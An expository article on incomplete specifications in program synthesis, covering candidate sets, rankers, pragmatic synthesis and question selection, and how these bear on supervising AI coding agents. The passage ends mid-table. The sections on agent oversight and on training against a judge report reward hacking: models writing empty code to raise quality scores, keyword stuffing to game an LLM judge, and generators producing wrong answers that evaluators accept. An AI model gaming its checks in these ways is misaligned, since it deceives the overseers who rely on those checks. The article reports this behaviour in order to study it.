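# Incomplete Specifications in Program Synthesis and the Oversight of AI Coding Agents

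## What a specification leaves open

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of computer programs from a statement of what they should do. A compiler translates code that already specifies every step, whereas a synthesizer searches a space of possible programs for one that meets given constraints. The survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) describes two obstacles. The search is hard because the number of programs in any non-trivial language grows exponentially with program length. Users also struggle to express what they want, a problem that faster search does not solve.

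A specification is any checkable statement of what a program should do. The user's intent is the behaviour the user wants, including on inputs the specification does not mention. Intent may itself be unfinished. Gulwani and colleagues observe that users often do not imagine the full scope of what they want until they begin working with a programmer or synthesizer.

Logical formulas are the most exacting kind of specification. Gulwani and Jain, in *Programming by Examples*, give a classic exercise, the specification of sorting. The program takes an array A of n numbers and must return an array B such that

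B[i] ≤ B[i+1] for every i from 1 to n − 1, and B is a permutation of A.

Without the second clause, a program could return n zeros for every input and satisfy the formula. With both clauses, the formula fixes the output for every possible array. A test suite is a weaker specification. It is a collection of inputs, each with an expected output or a property that the output must have, and a computer can run it automatically. Passing it shows only that the program meets those requirements on those inputs. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that testing checks finitely many inputs, whereas a proof covers all of them.

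Early synthesizers used theorem provers to construct a proof from a complete formal specification, then extracted a program from the proof. But a complete specification was often as complicated as the program itself, and working engineers seldom supply one. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic Programming* that software engineers are reluctant to write formal specifications and that large systems lack a formal description of intent.

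Programming by example is the easier alternative. The user supplies a few pairs of inputs and outputs, and the synthesizer looks for a program that reproduces them. The best-known system is FlashFill, which Microsoft released as a feature of Excel 2013. A user types the result she wants in a row or two, and FlashFill fills in the rest.

FlashFill does not search through all possible programs. It searches a domain-specific language (DSL), which is a small programming language for one kind of task and which limits what the synthesizer can produce. Gulwani and Jain present a stripped-down version with three operations on text: write a constant string, copy the part of a string between two positions, and join strings together. A position is either a number or a place where the text matches a pattern, such as the first space. This is enough to turn "evan chang" into "evanchang@cs.colorado.edu".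 The program copies everything before the first space, copies everything after the last space, and adds a constant. The little language cannot express sorting, and it has no way to check which input has arrived and act accordingly. (The full FlashFill language does have conditionals.)

### The candidate set

Take a language L and a specification φ. The candidate set is the set of all programs in L that satisfy φ:

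C = { P ∈ L : P ⊨ φ }

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". When φ consists of m examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with an output yᵢ, a program P satisfies φ exactly when P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to m. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) also allows an example to state a property of the output instead of the output itself, such as the first few items of a long list. A specification is incomplete when at least one program in C is not what the user intended. A richer language L lets users do more, but it also tends to admit more unintended programs that fit the same examples, because C depends on L as well as on φ.

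In an example that Lahiri discusses, a user asks for a program that will "remove duplicates" from a list of whole numbers. She may want to keep one copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], or to drop every number that occurs more than once, which would give [1,3,4]. Given this request, a typical language model writes a one-line program for the first reading. If she adds the example [1,2,3] → [1,2,3] to clarify, both readings still fit, and so do two programs that nobody would want.

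| Program | Output on [1,2,3] | Output on [1,2,3,2,4] |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,4] |
| Drop every number that occurs more than once | [1,2,3] | [1,3,4] |
| Return the list unchanged | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3,2,4] |
| Return [1,2,3] whatever the input | [1,2,3] | [1,2,3] |

The example cannot distinguish the readings because it contains no repeated number. If the user had written [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,3,4], she would have eliminated three of the four programs.

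Deployed systems often have to choose among far more than four candidates. Singh and Gulwani, in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, describe an Excel user with a column of first names who wanted to put "Mr." before each. Her one example was "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". The M has to be a constant because there is no M in "Roger", but the r could also come from the input, since "Roger" begins and ends with that letter. FlashFill finds more than 10³ expressions that obtain an r from the input, and more than 10⁴ that obtain "Roger". Any of the former can be combined with any of the latter, giving more than 10⁷ programs consistent with a single example. Every program that takes the r from the input is wrong. For instance, one that lowercases the first letter of the name would turn the next entry in the column, "Simon", into "Ms. Simon".

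*Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time* (Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues, 2019) describes a user who wants to extract the year from bibliographic notes and gives one example, "Missing page numbers, 1993" → "1993". Millions of programs fit this example, but only a handful also work on the other notes. "Extract the first number" and "extract the last number" both return 1993 here, but on "64-67, 1995" the first program returns 64 instead of 1995. For data-cleaning tasks in general, Gulwani and colleagues put the candidate set at up to 10²⁰ programs, and Le and colleagues mention sets of up to 10⁵⁰.

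Having many candidate programs is a problem only when some of them match the user's intent on the examples but depart from it on other inputs. Many of the programs for "Mr. Roger" differ only in how they copy the name and behave identically on every name in the column, so any of them would work.

No computer can list 10²⁰ programs, so a synthesizer keeps them in a version space, a data structure that stores the interchangeable parts of programs without listing every combination. In the "Mr. Roger" case, about 11,000 stored expressions (10³ + 10⁴) can represent ten million programs (10³ × 10⁴), because storage grows with the sum of the alternatives while the number of programs grows with their product. The synthesizer can then filter or rank the entire candidate set without processing the programs one at a time. According to *NoFAQ* (2016), a paper on automatically repairing faulty commands,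 the idea comes from Mitchell's work in machine learning, and Lau and colleagues later used it in SmartEdit, a system that learned programs from demonstrations.

### Ambiguous, partial and wrong specifications

So far, "incomplete" has described any specification that an unintended program can satisfy. But a specification can fail its user for different reasons, and these call for different remedies.

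An ambiguous specification, such as "remove duplicates", has several readings. Each reading, once written out, gives its own φ and therefore its own candidate set. The remedy is to find out which reading the user meant.

A partial specification may be unambiguous and still leave some of the program's behaviour unconstrained. Lahiri's repair of the duplicates request, for example, expresses the second reading as a postcondition, a condition that the output must meet when the program finishes. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. It is unambiguous and excludes the "keep one copy" program. But for the input [1,2,3,2,4], it accepts [4,3,1] as well as [1,3,4], because it does not constrain order. It also accepts [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate, because neither clause limits how often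 a number may appear in the result.

A wrong specification contradicts the user's intent, so it rejects behaviour that the user wants. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an example from a healthcare practice whose software an AI system had written. An automatic monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. Adding conditions to the monitor's check would not have helped, because one of its existing conditions was wrong.

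Let P* be the intended program, and suppose that L can express it. If the specification is merely partial, the candidate set C contains P* along with programs the user does not want, and a good method of choosing can still find P*. If the specification is wrong, C does not contain P*, so no method of choosing from C can produce it. Ambiguity arises earlier, before anyone has settled which φ is meant. These defects can occur together, since a test suite may contain a mistaken test and also leave half the program unchecked. An ambiguous request can also become a partial specification when someone writes it down as examples. The example [1,2,3] → [1,2,3] has only one meaning, but it fits both readings of "remove duplicates".

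Repairing any of these defects requires an oracle, meaning someone or something that can determine the correct output for a given input. An older program that everyone trusts could be the oracle for sorting, but only the user can be the oracle for "remove duplicates". Lahiri makes the general claim that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

### The supervisor of a coding agent

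A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human intervention. Ferris and Bonilla describe it as a loop in which the model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a test, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The loop repeats until the model submits the task or the process terminates. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using such agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

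People typically describe tasks to agents in ordinary language, which can be misread. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents, a sample not intended to be representative. The most common reason they gave for stepping in while an agent worked was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). About half (51%) had stepped in because the agent changed more than they had requested, and 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

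A supervisor could in principle catch these errors by reading the code. But 69% of the same developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with what agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so the 45% figure deserves some caution, though it is consistent with the 69% from the independent survey.

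Many developers still read the code that agents write. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers compared the agent's output with the requirements, 56% inspected the changed lines, and only 38% relied on automated tests. About half still carefully reviewed most or all of the code. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026), a paper on largely autonomous software development, cites an earlier finding that 69% of professional developers carefully reviewed every change an agent made. That earlier research also found that developers on unfamiliar tasks instead let the agent lead and watched what the program did.

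People therefore rely most on tests where reading the code is least feasible. The person in charge of the healthcare software had no formal training in software engineering. She could open a page in a private trial version and see whether it behaved as she wanted, but she depended on automatic checks to tell whether a backup was usable. Ferris and Bonilla compare her position with that of programmers after FORTRAN arrived in the 1950s. Once compilers wrote the machine code, checking every instruction by hand became impractical, and engineers came to rely on proofs of correctness and standard test suites. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because a compiler does not have to guess what an underspecified request means and does not modify its own tests.

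*The Kitchen Loop* turns this reliance into a policy of making the tests so rigorous that code which passes them needs no line-by-line audit. The tests must check real outcomes and must not be unit tests from the agent that wrote the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why this condition matters in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. If an AI model writes both the program and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user has to check both the code and whether the tests capture her intent.

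Passing even independent tests shows only that a program is in their candidate set, which means it satisfies the letter of the specification, whether or not it does what the user wanted. In any general-purpose language, one can write a program that passes any given finite list of input-output tests by looking up each tested input in a table and returning the expected output, but does nothing sensible with any other input. Gulwani and Jain's stripped-down text language excludes such programs, at least once two examples have different outputs, because it has no way to distinguish one input from another. Coding agents normally write in languages that allow them.

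The gap can also be subtler. In the healthcare case, several of the backup monitors checked only that certain intermediate events had occurred, so they could pass even if no usable backup existed. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" when an AI system scores well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure stands for.

The supervisor of a coding agent is thus in much the same position as the FlashFill user with her single example, except that the language is vastly larger and nobody has computed a version space. She receives only one of the possible candidates. Program synthesis researchers have studied a smaller version of this problem for years. They have developed ways to rank candidates by how likely each is to be the intended one, find questions whose answers distinguish between them, guard against programs that overfit the tests, and measure how much a formal specification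 leaves out. Which of these techniques would help the supervisor?

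## Ranking the programs that fit the examples

A FlashFill user who has typed one example expects a full column, so FlashFill has to run one of the many programs that fit it. It chooses by ranking. A ranking function gives every program a score, and the synthesizer returns the member of the candidate set C with the highest score:

P̂ = argmax score(P), over all P in C

The usual justification for such a score is Bayesian. Some programs are likelier than others to be what a user wants, even before she gives an example. If Pr(P) is this prior probability, then after seeing the specification φ

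Pr(P | φ) ∝ Pr(φ | P) × Pr(P)

In the simplest model, Pr(φ | P) is 1 if P satisfies φ and 0 if it does not. The specification rules out programs that don't satisfy it, and the prior ranks the rest. Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, call a synthesizer built this way "literal". In such a synthesizer, an example cannot reverse the order of two programs that both fit it.

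### Simplicity as a prior

The traditional prior favours simple programs. Gulwani and Jain find two rules useful in many domains: prefer small programs, and prefer programs with few constants. The second rule favours programs that generalize, since a constant stays the same whatever the input. FlashFill's first ranking function, which was handwritten, followed the same philosophy. It favoured programs that joined fewer pieces of text, used simpler patterns, and located text by pattern instead of by counting characters.

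Two of the cases that Singh and Gulwani collected from Excel users show why rules like these can fail. In the "Mr. Roger" case, the "r" of "Mr." has to be a constant, which suggests treating very short pieces of output as constants. But another user, who wanted to abbreviate first names, gave the example "Mark Sipser" → "M.Sipser", where the equally short "M" must come from the input. A program that treats the "M" as a constant turns the next name, "Louis Johnson", into "M.Johnson". A rule that copies from the input wherever possible would handle this case correctly but get "Mr. Roger" wrong.

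Most people would see the difference at once, and Singh and Gulwani tried to write down the clues. The "r" is one character out of nine, and the characters on either side of it ("M" and ".") are constants. The "M" is a capital letter that has the same case in the input, and users often need to extract the first capital letter. Each clue is weak evidence, so a ranker has to weigh them against each other.

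A third user wanted the city from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". The short programs "take the third word" and "take the text between the commas" both return "Cambridge", but when the city is Los Angeles, the first returns only "Los". The useful clue this time is that the same symbol, a comma, comes before and after the city.

### Learning the weights

Singh and Gulwani let a machine-learning algorithm set the weights. Their score is linear in a list of numerical features g₁, …, gₘ:

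score(P) = w₀ + w₁g₁ + … + wₘgₘ

The features include whether a piece of output is a constant, how long it is relative to the whole output, whether its case changes, and how often a pattern occurs in practice. Some describe the example as well as the program, so the score is not strictly a prior, though it is used like one.

Training requires programs with the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and Singh and Gulwani generated the labels automatically. Each training task came with several examples. The synthesizer computed all programs that fit one of them, then labelled a program correct if it also fitted the others and incorrect if it did not. For each example, the loss is

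sign( highest score of any incorrect program − highest score of any correct program )

Singh and Gulwani's loss is +1 when an incorrect program ranks first and −1 when a correct one does. FlashFill runs only the top-ranked program, and any correct program fills the column correctly, so it needs only one correct program to rank first. A search engine has to put many relevant pages above the irrelevant ones because its users read down the list. Suppose the correct programs score 9, 2 and 1 and the incorrect ones score 8 and 7. A loss that compared every correct program with every incorrect one would count four mistakes and adjust the weights to fix them, perhaps making the ranking worse for another task. Singh and Gulwani's loss counts no mistakes here because the program that scores 9 is correct. The sign and maximum functions in the loss are not smooth, so Singh and Gulwani replaced them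 with smooth approximations. They then ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points because it can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

The ranker also has to find the best program without listing every candidate. Singh and Gulwani therefore learned separate ranking functions for text positions, individual pieces of output, and the way the pieces are joined. The synthesizer then uses a method similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the best way to join the pieces. The learned ranker added about 20 milliseconds per task on average.

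The test of the learned ranker used 175 tasks from the Excel product team and from help forums. Users would have to give an average of 1.48 examples with the ranker, compared with 4.17 with the handwritten simplicity rules. In one random split of the data, with 123 tasks for testing, the ranker needed only one example for 91 tasks (74%), while the simplicity rules never succeeded with one. With two examples, the ranker succeeded on 110 tasks and the simplicity rules on 18. Each task had only five examples, so a program counted as correct if it reproduced those five outputs, and some of these programs might still have failed on a sixth row.

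Gulwani and Jain report a larger comparison, using a different learned ranker that scores parts of programs during the search. They trained it on about 100 tasks and tested it on 640 others. The table shows the share of tasks for which the top-ranked program was correct.

| Ranking method | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Shortest program | 0.37 | 0.69 |
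| Fewest constants | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Shortest program and fewest constants combined | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Learned ranker | 0.65 | 0.81 |

With one example, the learned ranker does much better than choosing the simplest program, which in turn does much better than choosing at random. But a second example raises the score of random choice to 0.60, close to what the learned ranker achieves with one, so more information from the user can help almost as much as a good prior. With one example, the learned ranker placed a correct program in its top ten in 79% of tasks. In about one task in seven, it returned an incorrect program even though a correct one was in the top ten.

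### Ranking by outputs

Sometimes a synthesizer can't rank programs by their own features alone. When the task is to extract years from bibliographic notes, "extract the first number" and "extract the last number" are equally short and equally natural. But the synthesizer can run both programs on the notes the user gave no example for. The last numbers all look like years, while the first numbers are more varied. Gulwani and Jain describe rankers that score this kind of regularity using features such as whether the outputs are all years or all names of people, how much the numbers vary, and how many characters each output has. They credit Ellis and Gulwani with observing that programs should rank higher when their outputs on new rows resemble the outputs the user gave.

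This method draws evidence from inputs without a supplied answer, which users usually have plenty of. It assumes that correct outputs look alike. If one row in a column really is an exception, the same features would favour a program that makes that row's output look like the others.

### Assuming that the user chose her example on purpose

A literal synthesizer ignores that a person chose the example. Suppose a user wants a regular expression (a pattern that matches some strings of characters and not others) and gives "123-7890" as a string it should match. A pattern that matches every string fits this example, but Pu and colleagues point out that someone who wanted that pattern would be unlikely to choose a telephone number as an example. Pragmatic synthesis builds this reasoning into the ranking, using a model of human communication called Rational Speech Acts.

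Pu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with four patterns and four possible example strings: 0, 00, 01 and 001. The user gives 01.

| Pattern | Strings it matches | Chance that an informative user would pick 01 | Probability after seeing 01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two 0s, then one or more 1s | 001 | 0 | 0 |
| One or more 0s, then exactly one 1 | 01, 001 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
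| One or more 0s, then any number of 1s or none | 0, 00, 01, 001 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Two patterns match 01, and a literal synthesizer with no other preference gives each a probability of one half. The pragmatic calculation assumes that the user picks each string in proportion to the chance that a literal synthesizer would guess her pattern from it. If she wants "exactly one 1", she can use 01, which gives a chance of 1/2, or 001, which gives 1/3. She therefore picks 01 with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.60. If she wants the more permissive pattern, she can use any of the four strings, and 00 would identify it with certainty. She then picks 01 with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1) = 0.21. Rescaling 0.60 and 0.21 to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.74 for "exactly one 1" and 0.26 for the more permissive pattern.

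The full calculation compares every program with every other program and every possible example, which is too slow for a live system with thousands of programs. Pu and colleagues ran it in advance on simulated conversations and compressed the results into one fixed ranking. They proved that when the user gives a single example, some fixed ranking reproduces the pragmatic order exactly. With several examples, two programs can switch order depending on which examples the user gave, so a fixed ranking is only an approximation.

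Eight participants from the researchers' own institution tested the compressed ranking on a language of 3,500 regular expressions. Each participant tried to convey each of four target expressions to both a literal and a pragmatic synthesizer, giving example strings one at a time and seeing the synthesizer's best guess after each string. The synthesizers appeared in random order as a "green robot" and a "blue robot". The pragmatic synthesizer found the target in 30 of 32 attempts (93.75%), and the literal one in 21 of 32 (65.63%).

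That experiment was small, but a second one found a gap of similar size. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu trained a neural network on simulated pragmatic conversations and tested it in a richer language of regular expressions. Eleven participants worked through 340 expressions in all, with up to ten examples for each. The pragmatic network succeeded 66.1% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a literal one. A network trained on human-written examples reached 58.7%, so the simulated conversations were at least as useful as human data.

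Everyone in these studies knew the target and had to communicate it. Ordinary users may not choose their examples so carefully. The Excel user who typed "Mr. Roger" probably did so because Roger was the first name in her column. But few other names begin and end with "r", so a synthesizer designed to assume that users pick informative examples could wrongly treat those letters as significant.

### Silent failure

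The main objection to ranking is that a good ranker's mistakes are hard to notice. FlashFill fills the column in the same way whether the winning program was far ahead or barely ahead of a rival that produces a different output for row 40. A poor ranker makes mistakes in the first few rows, where the user will see them and add an example, whereas a good ranker gets the ordinary rows right and leaves mistakes only in the unusual rows, which the user is least likely to check.

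John Walkenbach, a well-known author of Excel textbooks, raised this worry about FlashFill. He called it a great concept that could lead to "lots of bad data". In the passage that Le and colleagues quote, he predicted that many users would look at a few of the filled cells and "just assume that it worked". *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, by Mayer, Soares and colleagues, also quotes his warning that most of the extracted data would be fine, but a user who did not check the results closely could miss the exceptions.

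Le and colleagues, several of whom worked on these systems at Microsoft, largely agree, describing ranking as "not a complete solution". FlashFill's design assumes a spreadsheet small enough for the user to look over the results, but looking over a large one is cumbersome or impossible. Reading the program instead of its output helps little. When Microsoft added an option to display the programs behind FlashExtract, a related tool that extracts data from text files, one expert user said, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

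Even a more accurate ranker gives users no warning when it is wrong. After one example, the learned ranker was wrong on 32 of Singh and Gulwani's 123 test tasks, and nothing on the screen would have shown the user which 32. The synthesizer can check whether its leading candidates give different outputs on any row, but a system that only ranks does not use this information. Mayer and colleagues built FlashProg, which shows users the alternatives or asks about them, and found that both approaches reduced errors.

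### Selecting among samples from a language model

A language model writes programs one at a time, with some randomness, rather than building a version space, and none of the programs is guaranteed to fit the tests. A developer who wants several candidates has to sample the model repeatedly and then select one. Two numbers bound what selection can achieve: pass@1, the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@N, the share of tasks for which at least one of N samples is correct. No method of choosing among the N samples can beat pass@N.

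When the developer has tests, she can proceed much as FlashFill does. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) runs every sampled program on the available tests, discards those that fail, and from the rest returns the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token (a token is a short piece of text). The model's probabilities serve as the prior. Often there are few tests or none, so the system has to produce its own evidence.

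In 2022, OpenAI's Codex models could often solve a problem in a hundred attempts but not in one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the smallest model solved 77.4% with a hundred attempts at each problem and 33.5% with one. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential early method for choosing among the attempts. The same model writes test cases as well as programs. The method runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. If two programs both pass the same three tests, their group scores 6 and ranks above a lone program that passes four. With the strongest Codex model, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt from 47.0% to 65.8%. On much harder competition problems, the share rose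 only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

Chen and colleagues state that their method assumes programs and tests are independent samples and incorrect programs are diverse enough to rarely agree by chance.

Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, also select programs by agreement, but without generated tests. They first discard programs that fail the examples published with the problem. A symbolic execution engine, which reasons about whole classes of inputs at once, then searches for an input on which two programs give different results. If it finds none within a time limit, the two programs go into the same group, and the method picks a program from the largest group. Cho and colleagues compared several selectors on ten samples from each of seven models, and the averages over the models were as follows.

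| Selection method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection (pass@1) | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| The model judges its own samples | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| CodeT (generated tests) | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| Published examples, then largest group | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| Ceiling (pass@10) | 87.3% | 70.4% |

HumanEval+ is HumanEval with a larger set of hidden tests, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems. Asking a model to pick the best of its own programs worked barely better than picking one at random. The models were small, with 4 to 20 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might well do better. Running the programs helped more, and the best method also used the published examples, which are evidence from outside the model. Cho and colleagues warn that programs can agree and still be wrong, because a model that confidently misreads a problem can produce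 many programs with the same mistake.

Galanti and colleagues measured where selection goes wrong. It can fail because none of the sampled programs is correct, because the tests give a correct and an incorrect program identical results, or because the selection rule chooses badly even though the results differ. With 500 samples and generated tests, bad choices by the selection rule lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while tests that did not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones lowered it by 5.4 to 18.6 points. Such tests are like the example [1,2,3] → [1,2,3] for "remove duplicates", and a better way of counting votes cannot supply the information they lack. The effect was clearest on the BigCodeBench benchmark, where a compressed 7-billion-parameter model solved 46.3% of tasks in one attempt, 53.5% when it chose among 50 attempts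 using tests it had written, and 67.9% when it chose using some of the benchmark's own tests.

A model's own tests are weakest when the model has misunderstood the task. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted one misleading sentence into each problem description and left the hidden tests unchanged. The model then wrote 64 programs and the tests for choosing among them. For the largest open model on HumanEval+, the accuracy of the selected program fell from 85.8% to 72.0%, and the share of tasks in which selection missed an available correct program rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. The same model also wrote fewer tests that contradicted the misleading sentence, which could have exposed the mistake. When He, Wang and colleagues kept the programs fixed and removed the misleading sentence only from the prompt for writing tests, selection missed fewer correct programs.

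This breaks the first of CodeT's assumptions, because the programs and the tests inherit the same error (and even separate models may share mistakes). An agent's own tests are therefore least likely to help a supervisor when the agent has misunderstood the task, which was the most common reason that developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave for interrupting an agent.

### Training a generator against its judge

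Another way to choose a program is to use a learned judge, a model that reads a program or any other answer and scores it. A judge can agree with people less often than it first appears to. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

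An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among ten samples, but the danger grows with the amount of optimization. Searching harder for a high score finds more programs that deserve one, and also more that score highly because of the judge's errors. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this reward overoptimization and traces its study to a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the researchers optimized a model against one learned score, the proxy, and measured quality with a separate "gold" score. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy kept rising. The gold score also came from a model, so the experiment shows two scores diverging and does not measure human judgement directly.

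Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. Best-of-n selection draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the generator unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the generator so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. FlashFill's ranker was closer to best-of-n selection, because the language and the examples fixed the set of candidate programs before ranking. When a generator is trained on the score, scoring errors also influence which candidates it produces.

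Recent experiments have produced such mistakes. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes a study in which a model optimized only for code quality wrote empty code or only comments, which maximized its quality score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote the prompt of another system, whose explanations were graded by an LLM judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of them. This raised the scores without breaking any rule or adding any meaning.

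*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) follows the process over a long training run, on reasoning problems instead of code. An evaluator answered questions about each solution, such as whether it was correct, and the answers determined the reward. Accuracy improved at first. Much later it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the generator had learned to produce incorrect solutions to which the evaluator answered "Yes". The generator's reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, evaluators that reason more are not necessarily harder to exploit.

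Training did not collapse when the evaluator's prompt included the true answer for just 1% of the problems. For a request like "remove duplicates", only the user can supply such answers, and she will not supply many, so a synthesizer has to choose carefully which inputs to ask her about.

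## Finding the question that separates the candidates

All four candidate programs for "remove duplicates" return [1,2,3] unchanged, so asking the user what it should become would waste her time. On [1,2,3,2,4] the same programs give four different outputs, so her answer would show which of them, if any, she wants. A distinguishing input is one on which at least two candidates disagree. At least one candidate must be wrong on that input, and the synthesizer can discard it once the user gives the right output. The synthesizer finds such an input by comparing the candidates, so it needs the user only for the answer.

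### The distinguishing-input loop

Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) built a synthesizer around this idea in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*. One application was malware, since malware writers often disguise their code. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) explains that a disguised program makes a poor logical specification, because translating it into logic would probably produce a large, complex formula. But an analyst can run the program on any input and record the output, so the program can be the oracle. The synthesizer looks for a short, readable program that behaves identically. This new program may combine components from a fixed library, such as addition and bitwise "and", but may not use loops.

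1. Run the oracle on one or more random inputs and record the outputs.
2. Find a program P₁ that reproduces every recorded output.
3. Search for a second program P₂ that also reproduces them, together with an input x for which P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x).
4. If the search succeeds, ask the oracle for the output on x, record it, and return to step 2.
5. If no such P₂ and x exist, return P₁.

An SMT solver carries out steps 2 and 3. It takes a logical formula about numbers or strings of bits and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. Samanta, in *Constraint-based Search, Part II*, shows how to encode a program as such values. Each component gets a whole number for the line it occupies and further numbers for the lines that supply its inputs. The solver then finds a program by finding numbers that satisfy the formula.

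A suitable task from Seshia's lecture slides is to turn off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a string of bits, so that 10110 becomes 10000. Suppose the first recorded example is 10100 → 10000. The program x & (x − 1), which turns off only the rightmost 1, fits this example. So does ((x | (x − 1)) + 1) & x, which turns off the whole run. (Here & and | mean bitwise "and" and "or".) The solver could find the input 10110, on which the shorter program returns 10100 and the longer one returns 10000. The oracle returns 10000, which eliminates the shorter program.

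When the loop ends, the program it returns, P₁, is correct on every input, provided that the library can express the intended program P* and the oracle has answered correctly. P* fits every recorded answer, and the loop ends only when no program that fits those answers differs from P₁ on any input. P* and P₁ therefore give the same output on every input.

Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so a finite set eventually has no disagreements left and the loop ends. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that the loop isn't guaranteed to end if the set is infinite. They treat the loop as one case of oracle-guided synthesis, in which a learner and an oracle exchange queries and responses of agreed types. Another case is counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a verifier checks each candidate against a formal specification. Polgreen,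 Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, note that most synthesis algorithms need a logical formula that defines correctness, but synthesis with distinguishing inputs does not. This makes the method attractive when the specification exists only in someone's head.

Seshia describes two possible outcomes if the library cannot express P*. The solver may report that no program fits the examples, which is at least a warning, or the loop may return a program that fits every example but is still wrong. Samanta's diagram of the method therefore ends with a separate check of the finished program. That check needs a verifier, which a spreadsheet user does not have.

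One of Seshia's two sample programs swapped two network addresses, and the other multiplied a number by 45. The synthesizer recovered a short version of each in less than half a second. Seshia notes that the number of questions depends on what a program computes, regardless of how heavily someone has disguised it.

A related quantity is the teaching dimension of a class of programs, which is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the target needs, in the worst case, to single it out. Suppose the candidates are the 1,000 rules "x > 0", "x > 1" and so on up to "x > 999", where x is a whole number. A user who wants "x > 499" can identify it with two examples: 499 fails and 500 passes. A synthesizer that has to find the rule by asking yes-or-no questions needs about ten, halving the range each time. The user can therefore need fewer examples than the synthesizer needs questions, but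 only if the user knows which examples are informative.

### Measuring what an answer is worth

The basic loop accepts any distinguishing input, even one that will probably eliminate only one program out of millions. *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the choice matters, using a language with only nine distinct programs. Each program takes two whole numbers, x and y. Suppose the user wants the program that returns the smaller number. Asking about (1, 2) and then (2, 1) eliminates the other eight programs. But a synthesizer that asked only about inputs with x = 0 and y ≥ 0 would never finish, because the smaller number would always be 0 and the program "return 0" would fit every answer.

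One way to compare questions is by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which program is right. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, their entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses the fact that the expected information gain from a question equals the entropy of its answer. This holds because each program gives exactly one output for each input, so uncertainty about the answer comes only from uncertainty about the program. The most informative question is therefore the one whose answer the synthesizer is least able to predict.

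Suppose eight candidates are equally likely. Choosing one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The table shows four ways a question might divide them by their outputs.

| Candidates giving each output | Information gain | Most candidates that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 / 1 | 0.54 bits | 7 |
| 4 / 4 | 1 bit | 4 |
| 5 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.55 bits | 5 |
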